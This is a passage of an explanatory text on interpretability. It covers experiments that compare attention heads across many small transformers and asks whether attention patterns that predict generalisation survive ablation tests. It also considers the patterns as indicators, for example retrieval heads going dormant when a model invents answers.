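A second experiment separates prediction from dependence more clearly. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammar should begin its question with "Does", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't". Both rules give the same result on the training sentences.

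In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers attended to the main clause's auxiliary on most familiar sentences. About 76% of these models favoured the grammatical rule on new sentences, compared with roughly 40% of the other 20 (calculated from the reported figures). Having such a head is therefore evidence that a model will favour the grammatical rule, but it is far from conclusive.

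Removing the heads' attention patterns barely changed the average probability of the grammatical choice. It rose by 0.2 percentage points when Li and colleagues substituted mean patterns and fell by 0.7 when they made attention uniform, and neither change was statistically significant. The attention pattern predicted the rule, but ablation gave no evidence that the model needed the pattern.

### What is a reading worth if it fails the causal test?

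Whether a reading can survive a failed ablation test depends partly on why it failed. In the question experiment, Li and colleagues removed every head that met their definition, but the definition covered only the first three layers and required a weight above 0.2. Heads in later layers or with lower weights could have supplied the same information. The removed heads might also be a by-product of learning the grammatical rule, with no role in applying it. Removing a wider set of heads would help distinguish these explanations.

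The result of an ablation also depends on the test data. In the bracket models, flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed the answers on new strings considerably. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who ablated the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that their attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues infer that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

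If the reading still fails after such checks, it can be useful as an indicator. Li and colleagues compare it to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers although the hair itself has no effect on pain. An attention pattern could similarly be a sign that a model is likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. But the association can weaken when conditions change, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests, so it needs retesting on new kinds of model.

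Such a reading is a poor guide to changing the model. Someone who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage the nested rule might well have weakened that rule.

These predictions also compare many models trained on the same task, whereas a researcher studying one head usually has a single model. The equivalent test for a single model is whether the head's behaviour predicts the model's answers on new prompts. For example, Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads stayed dormant when a model invented an answer. If that held on new documents, dormancy could warn of invented answers, whether or not ablation showed that the model needed those particular heads. The warning would have to work better than simpler signals, such as a low probability for the answer, just as Li and colleagues had to compare their heads with the training settings.
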